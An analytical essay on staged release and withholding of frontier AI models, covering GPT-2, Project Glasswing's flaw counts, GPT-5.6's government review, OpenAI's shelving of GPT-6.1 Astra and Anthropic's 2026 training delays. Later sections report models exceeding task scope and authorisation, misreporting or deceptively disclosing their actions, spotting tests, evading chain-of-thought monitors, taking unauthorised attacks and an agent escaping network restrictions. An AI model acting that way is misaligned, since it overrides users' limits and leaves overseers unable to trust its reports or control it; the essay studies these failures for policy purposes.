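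Companies also release ordinary products gradually. A firm may give a new email app to 1 per cent of its customers first, to see whether the app crashes and whether the servers can handle the load. Any failure mostly harms the app's users. A staged release of an AI model addresses harm to people who may never use the model, and a bad result must be able to stop the launch. A waiting list that only rations computing power is an ordinary rollout, even if the developer describes it as a precaution.

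Developers can stage a release by model size, user group or safeguards, and each method misses different risks.

| What changes between steps | What the developer can learn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model size: smaller, weaker versions come out first | Whether the risk grows as the model improves | Abilities that appear only in the largest version |
| Users: a few vetted organisations come first | How the model performs in real work, and how fast defenders can act on its results | What malicious users would do, because vetting is meant to keep them out |
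| Safeguards: the developer tries new protections on a less dangerous model, or starts strict and loosens them | How well the protections resist attack and how much honest work they block | Attacks that nobody has tried yet |

A plan for a hypothetical model that finds software flaws could combine users and safeguards like this:

| Who gets the model | Question | Condition for the next step | Decision |
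|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Is it as capable as the developer's own tests suggest? | Two assessors agree on what it can do | Day 30 |
| 50 organisations that maintain critical software | Can they repair flaws as fast as the model finds them? | Half of the serious flaws reported in the first month have patches | Day 90 |
| 2,000 vetted security professionals, with classifiers on | Do the classifiers stop attacks without stopping ordinary work? | Testers find no universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours, and false alarms stay below a set rate | Day 150 |
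| Everyone, with classifiers on | Does misuse appear at scale? | Access continues unless monitoring finds serious misuse | Every 90 days |

Committing to the numbers before the results come in matters more than the exact numbers. The developer should also say what would make it reconsider early. For example, if a rival publishes an equally capable model on day 40, making the 2,000 professionals wait until day 90 protects hardly anyone.

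### GPT-2, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that writes text, in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. In February 2019 it published a version with 124 million parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. It then published versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI could cancel later releases at any stage, but it could not withdraw a version once its weights were on the internet.

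Four outside institutions studied the larger models before their public release. Cornell University examined whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect text from modified versions.

In August OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers in Cornell's study found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of GPT-2's better articles, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

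By November, Cornell researchers had compared the versions by asking readers to rate the credibility of their text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small last increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. Staged release should work this way, since people could judge the next step by how much it differed from the previous one. But OpenAI had not said in advance how large an increase would have stopped it from publishing.

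In August OpenAI wrote that a working detector for generated text would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. By November its own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output. OpenAI considered that too low to rely on the detector alone, but still published the model. The Middlebury researchers had also shown that people could train GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version could change its plan. Neither did, and because OpenAI had stated no measure, outsiders could not tell how bad the findings would have had to be.

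OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse" over the nine months. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no instances of it, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The finding also concerned a weak model, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such systems grew more reliable and coherent.

Other groups caught up quickly. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Nobody had yet published a model the size of the full GPT-2, partly because several groups, including Hugging Face and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, also withheld large versions of their own systems. By November others had published larger models, and OpenAI completed its original plan mainly to give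 the field a test case of a full staged release.

OpenAI's nine-month staged release produced a good deal of information but very few fixes. The company published a detector, but fake text can't be fixed by installing a patch, as a software flaw can. OpenAI concluded that staged release, combined with sharing models privately with research partners, was likely to become a foundation of responsible publication.

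OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and admitted people from a waiting list until September, when it opened the service to everyone. It kept the model on its own computers, so it could adjust the filters as it saw what people tried to make. By September, however, anyone could download a rival image generator, Stable Diffusion. Its developer, Stability AI, had also planned a staged release, with hosted access first and the weights later, but according to Solaiman, someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release.

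Solaiman adds that serious research on social effects usually takes several weeks and sometimes years, so 12 days could have produced little information even without the leak. The gap between stages is sometimes just as short today. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of the model's hacking skills. Such a test can give defenders advance notice of a capable model, but neither institute can stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights.

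### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview by limiting which users had access. *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme on 7 April, reports that within weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Mythos Preview needed no human guidance to find nearly all of the flaws Anthropic described, and it built working attacks on many of them.

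Independent tests matter here because Anthropic had an interest in an impressive announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

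The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but only for defensive work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted eventually to offer everyone models of the same class, and said it would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model. This was sensible, because a failure there would have done less harm. Anthropic said general access had to wait for safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. But the plan lacked two of the four parts of a staged release, because it set no figure for how well the safeguards had to work and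 no date for deciding on general access. Anthropic promised to report publicly on the programme within 90 days, and published an update after 45 days.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. A week later, nine weeks after the original launch, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, a model of the same class with strict classifiers. The added organisations therefore got almost no head start on the model's general abilities. Their head start in finding and testing serious flaws lasted longer, because the classifiers blocked ordinary users from doing much of that work.

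### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

On 22 May, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. The internet company Cloudflare had found 400 of them, along with 1,600 less severe bugs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

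Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in them and rated 6,202 as high or critical. By 22 May, human reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved the high or critical rating. By then, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers, and they had patched 75.

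Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. The usual 90-day period before a flaw becomes public had barely begun for many reports. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some patches. Maintainers were also overloaded, and several had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because a serious one took two weeks to patch on average.

The totals for flaws of every severity can be compared with the autumn. Openwall (2026), a security site, reproduced Anthropic's count of reports and patches for May. Anthropic (2026) gives the later figures on its public dashboard, and these include flaws found by other Claude models.

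| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |

By November, the May reports were no longer recent enough to explain their low number of patches. Even if all 629 patches had been for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those flaws would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Some may not have needed one, because a report can turn out to be a duplicate or describe a fault that an attacker can't reach. But many probably remained unpatched because nobody had had time to fix them.

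The security company VulnCheck reached a much harsher conclusion in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual finds. It also counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 finds that Anthropic had withdrawn. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), 4,866 flaws had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed.

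The totals of 217 and 629 fixes come from two ways of counting. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 629 is the number of flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report, while 217 is the number marked "fixed" in the ledger. VulnCheck's claim that the project had added just 15 fixes since September depends on the narrower count. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) noted in September that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws. By that measure, the project gained 208 fixes in two months, so patching was slow but had not stalled. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its tone.

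VulnCheck is more convincing on the quality of the findings. Among the flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Anthropic's true positive rate, 94.2 per cent in November, covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, about a sixth of the total. It also counts duplicates as valid. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, found that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic were not security flaws, six were minor and nine still needed checking.

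By early November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws in time, which was the aim of the programme.

These counts leave out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired in their own products, which outsiders can't see and which may be most of the benefit. Companies can act faster on their own code. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. Anthropic says they were faster because they were fixing their own software and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Those flaws may not be comparable in severity, but the figure suggests that a shortage of people to write and check patches delayed repairs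 more than any shortage of AI models did.

During the nine weeks of restricted access, Anthropic and its partners learned that checking and patching flaws had become slower than finding them. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws, but open-source software had few visible repairs before general access.

### Schneier's objections

The security technologist Bruce Schneier doubted the project from the start, calling it "very much a PR play" that had worked because reporters repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically (Schneier, 2026, *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*). But he accepted that the new models were better at attacking software and could do it without human help. He also thought the problem was bigger than one model, since the security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's finds with older, cheaper models that anyone could use.

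Schneier's post also contains a good argument for acting quickly. He thinks defenders have an advantage for now, because finding a flaw for someone to fix is easier for an AI system than finding one and turning it into an attack. He expects this advantage to shrink as stronger models reach the public, in which case defenders would need the time most at the beginning.

In June, Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, observed that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release.

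He is right about the data. Anthropic had a reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but doing so also shielded its claims from scrutiny for months. It partly addressed this by publishing a coded fingerprint of each find, which lets outsiders check later that it has not altered the details. His claim that Mythos Preview was no better is harder to accept. Mozilla's results suggest otherwise, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. A reader commenting on Schneier's April post understood that Aisle had told the smaller models exactly where to look. If so, Mythos Preview had already done the search, which was the harder part of the work.

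A company that announces a model is too dangerous to sell may be acting cautiously, but it is also advertising its ability, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time. What the company did with the delay is the way to tell a useful restriction from a marketing campaign. Within seven weeks, Anthropic published unflattering numbers, including the 75 patches, which it would have had little reason to do if it had wanted only attention.

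### How soon others caught up

Lead time is the period before another developer offers an equivalent capability. Mythos Preview's lead over its nearest competitor was very short. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts on The Last Ones. This matched the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested, but not the later one. Both models also scored nearly 100 per cent on the longest tasks in AISI's narrower tests.

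Anthropic had predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months, but at least one company already had one, GPT-5.5. That company uses safeguards and can ban customers, so the model's release did not give every attacker the same ability. The first equivalent model whose weights anyone can download will be a greater threat to defenders.

AISI measured that gap in July. The open-weight model best at hacking was then GLM-5.2, released in June. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on narrow tasks, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, in another comparison. Open-weight models were therefore four to seven months behind, and none had yet matched Mythos Preview. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have been due between August and November 2026. This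 estimate is rough because it rests on a single open-weight model and Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance.

According to The Decoder, AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as the time defenders have to prepare. That time is valuable partly because the most capable models are improving quickly. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both April models exceeded that trend. In April no model had shown that it could do more than take over a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two Astra models had solved the much harder Zero Energy range by December. A developer that waits for perfect information about one model may not get it until a stronger model has replaced it.

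### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had the shortest staged release of the three language models, and the US government requested the staging. According to Fortune (2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June had limited the government's voluntary early access to new models to 30 days. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked it to limit the launch while the administration worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

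OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June, all with government approval (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, after 13 days of restricted access (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

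OpenAI cooperated because it thought this was the best route to a wide release, but it did not want the arrangement to last. It argued that such a process keeps the best tools from users. Altman told employees that a government-curated customer list was not sustainable, Quartz (2026) reported. Quartz noted that the list went beyond the June order, which provided for government agencies to get early access, but not for the government to choose customers.

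Supporters of the review consider it better than a reckless launch or a ban, according to TNW (2026). Brad Smith of Microsoft complains in the same article that the United States now regulates AI without clear, transparent rules, so companies have to negotiate each case. His complaint applies to the design of the stage. Axios reported that officials supported a broad launch unless the extra testing raised concerns. No company could have known in advance what would count as a concern under this loose stopping condition, and no outsider could have checked whether officials had applied it fairly.

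The 13 days may have given officials useful information, since OpenAI said testing would continue during the preview. Maintainers can't have repaired many flaws in that time, because they needed two weeks, on average, to patch a single serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. If repair had been the aim, it would have made more sense to choose customers for the software they maintain and give them several months. If the aim was to test the safeguards, government testers needed access, but officials did not need to approve each customer.

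### When the wait is worth it

The case for giving defenders time is strongest when the danger can be fixed and the people who can fix it get the model first. Software flaws can be patched, and Glasswing largely chose partners who could patch them. Defenders also need enough time to do so. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. A gap of four to seven months before open-weight models catch up leaves time for one such cycle, or perhaps two. Users then still have to install the patch, and attackers can study it to learn what it repairs.

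The argument for giving defenders early access is weaker when rivals can build the same model, but it still holds. One developer's delay can't stop others from building it, as OpenAI found with GPT-2, but the developer's lead only has to last until defenders have repaired the most dangerous flaws. A rival that catches up sooner may not cut that time short if its own model has good safeguards. If a rival without good safeguards is about to release an equivalent model, the developer should quickly give defenders wider access.

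Slow patching is the more serious practical problem. If maintainers can't keep up, finding more flaws adds to a list of unrepaired ones that attackers with similar models could also discover. Anthropic's initial support of up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations favoured finding flaws, although partners can also use the credits to write patches. In October Anthropic introduced an optional scanner for maintainers, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to those who asked for all its findings. This gets the reports out sooner but leaves volunteers to check them. Paying people to check reports and write patches would probably have achieved more per dollar than further scanning. It would also have helped smaller organisations, which depend heavily on software that others maintain. A researcher told IT Brew that how much Glasswing would benefit people with fewer resources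 was still a "huge, open question".

Learning from a limited release is a good reason for a stage of almost any length, provided the early users can show the developer what it needs to know. Fifty software companies were well placed to discover that patching was the bottleneck, but they could reveal very little about misuse because Anthropic had chosen them for their good intentions.

Even a random group of 50 would be too small. If none of them misused the model and the developer could detect every case, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the developer detected only half the cases, the rate could be nearly 12 per cent. If one user in 100,000 were an attacker, a model with a million users would have ten attackers, but a trial with 50 organisations would almost certainly include none.

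A developer's report of no misuse is only as reliable as its monitoring. OpenAI admitted this about GPT-2, whose weights people could run without OpenAI seeing how they used them. Developers can monitor a model they host, but outsiders used Mythos Preview without permission from the day it launched and reportedly avoided notice by keeping to harmless tasks. Developers can test their monitoring during an early stage by having an outside team deliberately misuse a few accounts without warning the monitoring staff. The share of those accounts that the staff catch, and how quickly they catch them, would be a better basis for opening the next stage than a statement that nobody had seen anything wrong.

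## Withholding or delaying a model

In a staged release, some outsiders get the model before others. A developer can also keep a finished model from everyone outside the company, or put off building the next one. OpenAI and Anthropic announced several such decisions in autumn 2026, and news reports often conflated them.

### Four separate decisions

| Decision | Danger it mainly addresses | What can continue | Example from autumn 2026 |
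|---|---|---|---|
| Shelve a finished model | Faults in that version | Sale of older models, and work on a replacement | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Postpone general release | Misuse by the public | Use by staff and, if the developer allows it, by vetted customers | Anthropic's new frontier models, until its misuse classifiers improve |
| Limit internal use | Unauthorised action by the model inside the company | Testing, and restricted use by staff | One of Anthropic's frontier models |
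| Postpone a training run | Theft or misbehaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet | Sale and use of every existing model | Anthropic's next model, from November to January |

A developer can make any one of these decisions without the others. It can withhold a model from the public while its own researchers use it, or postpone a training run while selling its most capable existing model. A report that a company has "paused" is therefore of little use unless it specifies which activity has stopped.

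Pausing a model's release is easily confused with delaying the training of the next one, as coverage of Anthropic's announcement on 30 November shows. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company had paused the release of its latest model, giving researchers six more weeks to strengthen its safeguards. But in the passages Johnson quotes from Dario Amodei's essay, Amodei ties the release pause to the quality of Anthropic's classifiers and gives no date. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the initial stage of training, for the next model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* and Scripps News distinguished the two delays. Someone who read only Johnson's article might expect a new model to be released in January, but Anthropic plans only to start training its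 next model then.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September it said it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on two standards, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. One was staying within the scope of a task and the user's authorisation, and the other was how it reported its work to the user.

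Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model could continue without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* reports that the model did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

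Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before a task is finished. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. For example, if an agent can't open a file it needs for a sales report, it could be lazy and hand in the report with a gap, or overreach and find somebody else's password. Training that rewards only finished reports would reward overreaching.

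The trade-off is real, but it explains only the first of the two failures. An agent can be persistent and still report truthfully what it did, so users don't have to accept false reporting to get persistence. An agent can also partly avoid the first failure by stopping to ask once it has tried every permitted route. Asking takes some of the user's time, which is presumably why developers don't want agents to do it too often.

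OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but will use the same base model, the product of pretraining, for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Jain said the company would look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour and use reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards desired behaviour, to correct it. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI also stopped a training run and temporarily halted similar work around that time, but for a different reason. An agent had got through a gap in the company's network restrictions.

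Outside experts mostly approved of the decision but disliked how OpenAI had reached it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news that companies would stop a release, but asked for independent oversight of such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted government-led regulation and thought slowing down was irrelevant. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate odd, because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

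Baronchelli's comparison also shows that AI lacks independent standards. Carmakers have to meet brake standards that they did not write, whereas OpenAI set its own standard, ran the tests and announced the result. Jain's statement included no scores. Baronchelli acknowledged that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm, so the experts could judge the principle of holding back a dangerous model but not whether it was justified for this one.

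Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying fault. That warning applies to the next model OpenAI released.

### What GPT-6.2 Astra's tests showed

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later; its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. Results relevant to GPT-6.1 Astra's two failures were mixed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, the version before the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI says added instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

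Other findings make the improvement harder to trust. The system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It was less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals in response. On most alignment tests it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. thezvi takes this as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become less reliable as models get better at spotting them.

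That conclusion goes somewhat further than the scores support. The published results compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, but omit the most useful comparison, with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had judged unfit. Outsiders can't tell how much the new model differs from the one that failed. OpenAI could settle this by publishing all three models' scores on the same tests, along with the score it required. Until then, the evidence suggests that OpenAI made more progress on scope than on candid reporting.

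### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

Amodei argues for slowing AI development enough to do it safely, but he opposes a full stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay of 30 November describes three delays that Anthropic had already made and one new rule.

Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to the essay Johnson quotes. The quoted passage doesn't define the standard. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, gives some evidence of what the company had been missing. It describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it answers, noting whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should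 look at it.

On Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of harmless conversations. These percentages are less reassuring than they look, because they were measured against another classifier, which makes its own mistakes. Since June the method has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, which is a good reason to doubt that the older methods were ready for stronger models. It assesses a conversation only after the model has answered, so it helps Anthropic find and ban an attacker but can't take back what the attacker has already learned.

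Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, restricting its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This is a considerable change in practice from February, when Anthropic set aside only 24 hours for an alignment review before giving employees Mythos Preview.

The third delay pushed pretraining of the next model back at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress. According to Mathur, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Before adopting major new training methods, it is also assessing whether they would make a model less safe or harder to monitor. This work is easier before a run than during one, when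 every change means lost time and computing power.

The new rule requires a 14-day wait before a model that advances the frontier can help improve its successors. It addresses a speed-up in model improvement. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, an outside group, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The blog Tech Trenches adds that METR's estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI.

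A 14-day wait is modest by comparison. Older models can presumably keep helping with research during the wait, so Anthropic loses only the difference between the old model's help and the new one's. Amodei claims only that the rule stops a model from starting work on its successor the moment its own training ends. Two weeks gives staff a chance to find an obvious fault, but a subtle one, such as a tendency to weaken safety checks only in rare circumstances, could easily take longer to find.

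### Risks that remain after non-release

Withholding a model from release does not stop its developer's staff from using it, and they are usually the first to do so. They may give it access to code, computing power and the company's other models that most customers could not provide. OpenAI says it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. It also has teams of its strongest models attack its containment to see whether they can reach the internet or contact agents that should be off limits. This is a better test than a checklist, but the attacking models may miss a route, or find one and not report it.

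Internal use also creates a political problem, because a company that keeps its best model to itself gains a research advantage while the public and most officials don't know what the model can do. The mandatory risk assessments that Amodei wants for internal models would therefore matter more as developers withhold more models.

Non-release prevents public access to a model, but the weights remain on the developer's computers, where someone could steal them. Withholding a model also does not stop others from building an equivalent, as happened with GPT-5.5 within weeks of Mythos Preview.

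Withholding a model also leaves the public using those already on sale. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected people only from whatever made it worse than GPT-6 Astra, which was already available. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises before its release, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model carried out an unauthorised attack through software that its target relied on, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have guessed that the exercise was simulated.

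Independent researchers also can't study a model they can't use. Anthropic watched real conversations and found misuse that its other methods had missed, but a withheld model doesn't produce such conversations. Baronchelli points out that groups of interacting agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict. A shelved model with a known fault would be especially useful for finding the causes of such faults. OpenAI could let one or two of its outside assessors study GPT-6.1 Astra on secure computers, and publish the results of its own search for the root cause.

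### What the delay can buy

The surest benefit of withholding a model is that members of the public can't misuse it without access. Unlike classifiers, this protection doesn't depend on detecting misuse. It matters most when the safeguards are weak and the possible harm is irreversible.

A delay also gives the developer time to fix problems, but only if people use it for that. Anthropic's transfer of staff is a good sign because it takes people away from building the next product. Six weeks is long enough to fix many software flaws or retrain a classifier, but not to solve alignment. Amodei's September essay argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The January date provides roughly a tenth of the shorter period.

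The third benefit is the signal to other companies, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, and that the same example also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence.

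It is hard to tell who is following whom. OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did, which fits Amodei's account. But InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that a footnote in the November essay acknowledges OpenAI had been assessing the risks of internal training and use since the summer. OpenAI also had a severe incident of its own to react to. No other developer is known to have postponed a training run because Anthropic did.

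### Is it publicity?

In 2019 some researchers dismissed the withholding of GPT-2 as a stunt, The Decoder recalls. The blog Tech Trenches makes the same charge against Anthropic, pointing to the timing. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the essay followed 11 days later. The company had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in early November, so the products that would earn money that quarter were already on sale. The shares closed up 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay. The blog concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the announcement can't explain the whole rise.

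The same post contains the best answer to the charge. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month, and it listed the delay among the risks to investors. A false statement there could have had legal consequences, which is why even this critic believes that Anthropic delayed something. Anthropic also warned in the filing that safety measures could slow it relative to its competitors.

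Amodei cites an earlier delay as evidence of sincerity. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he said in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos for four months, which he thought had probably used up much of a lead of several months. The four-month figure overstates the deliberate delay because it starts in February, when Anthropic's staff first got the model, and the company would have needed some of that time to test and prepare any launch. Still, Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview in April and instead gave it to selected partners.

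Publicity is a weaker explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI was about to hold its developer conference, and telling customers that its new model misreported its own work was a poor way to promote it. Another test of a company's sincerity is whether it would accept outside control. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to bar OpenAI from starting new training runs without independent oversight, and has challenged Sam Altman to support the request.

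### Can anyone outside verify a pause?

Hardly anyone can currently verify that a company has delayed training out of caution. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Training schedules also slip for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or bad data, and a company could call such a delay caution. The 14-day rule is even harder to check because it exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts. For example, a study of how to make models follow instructions might make them both safer and more capable.

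Embedded evaluators are the natural people to check. Amodei wrote in September that they could confirm "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. For a training delay, an evaluator would need three things:

- a dated plan, lodged before the delay starts, that defines which run will wait and what has to improve before it begins
- the records of which jobs used the company's computing clusters, since a large pretraining run occupies a great many chips for a long time
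- permission to publish the result, including any exemptions the company granted itself.

The same records would show which research jobs called a new model during its first 14 days. The evaluator could read a sample of the jobs the company had labelled as safety work.

None of this would reveal a project hidden on computers the evaluator didn't know about, but it would make cheating much harder because many employees would have to keep the secret. METR already has access to most of Anthropic's internal systems, so Anthropic could ask it to report on the January start date and the first 14-day wait. thezvi complains that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, and such a report would be a useful test of how much access evaluators have.

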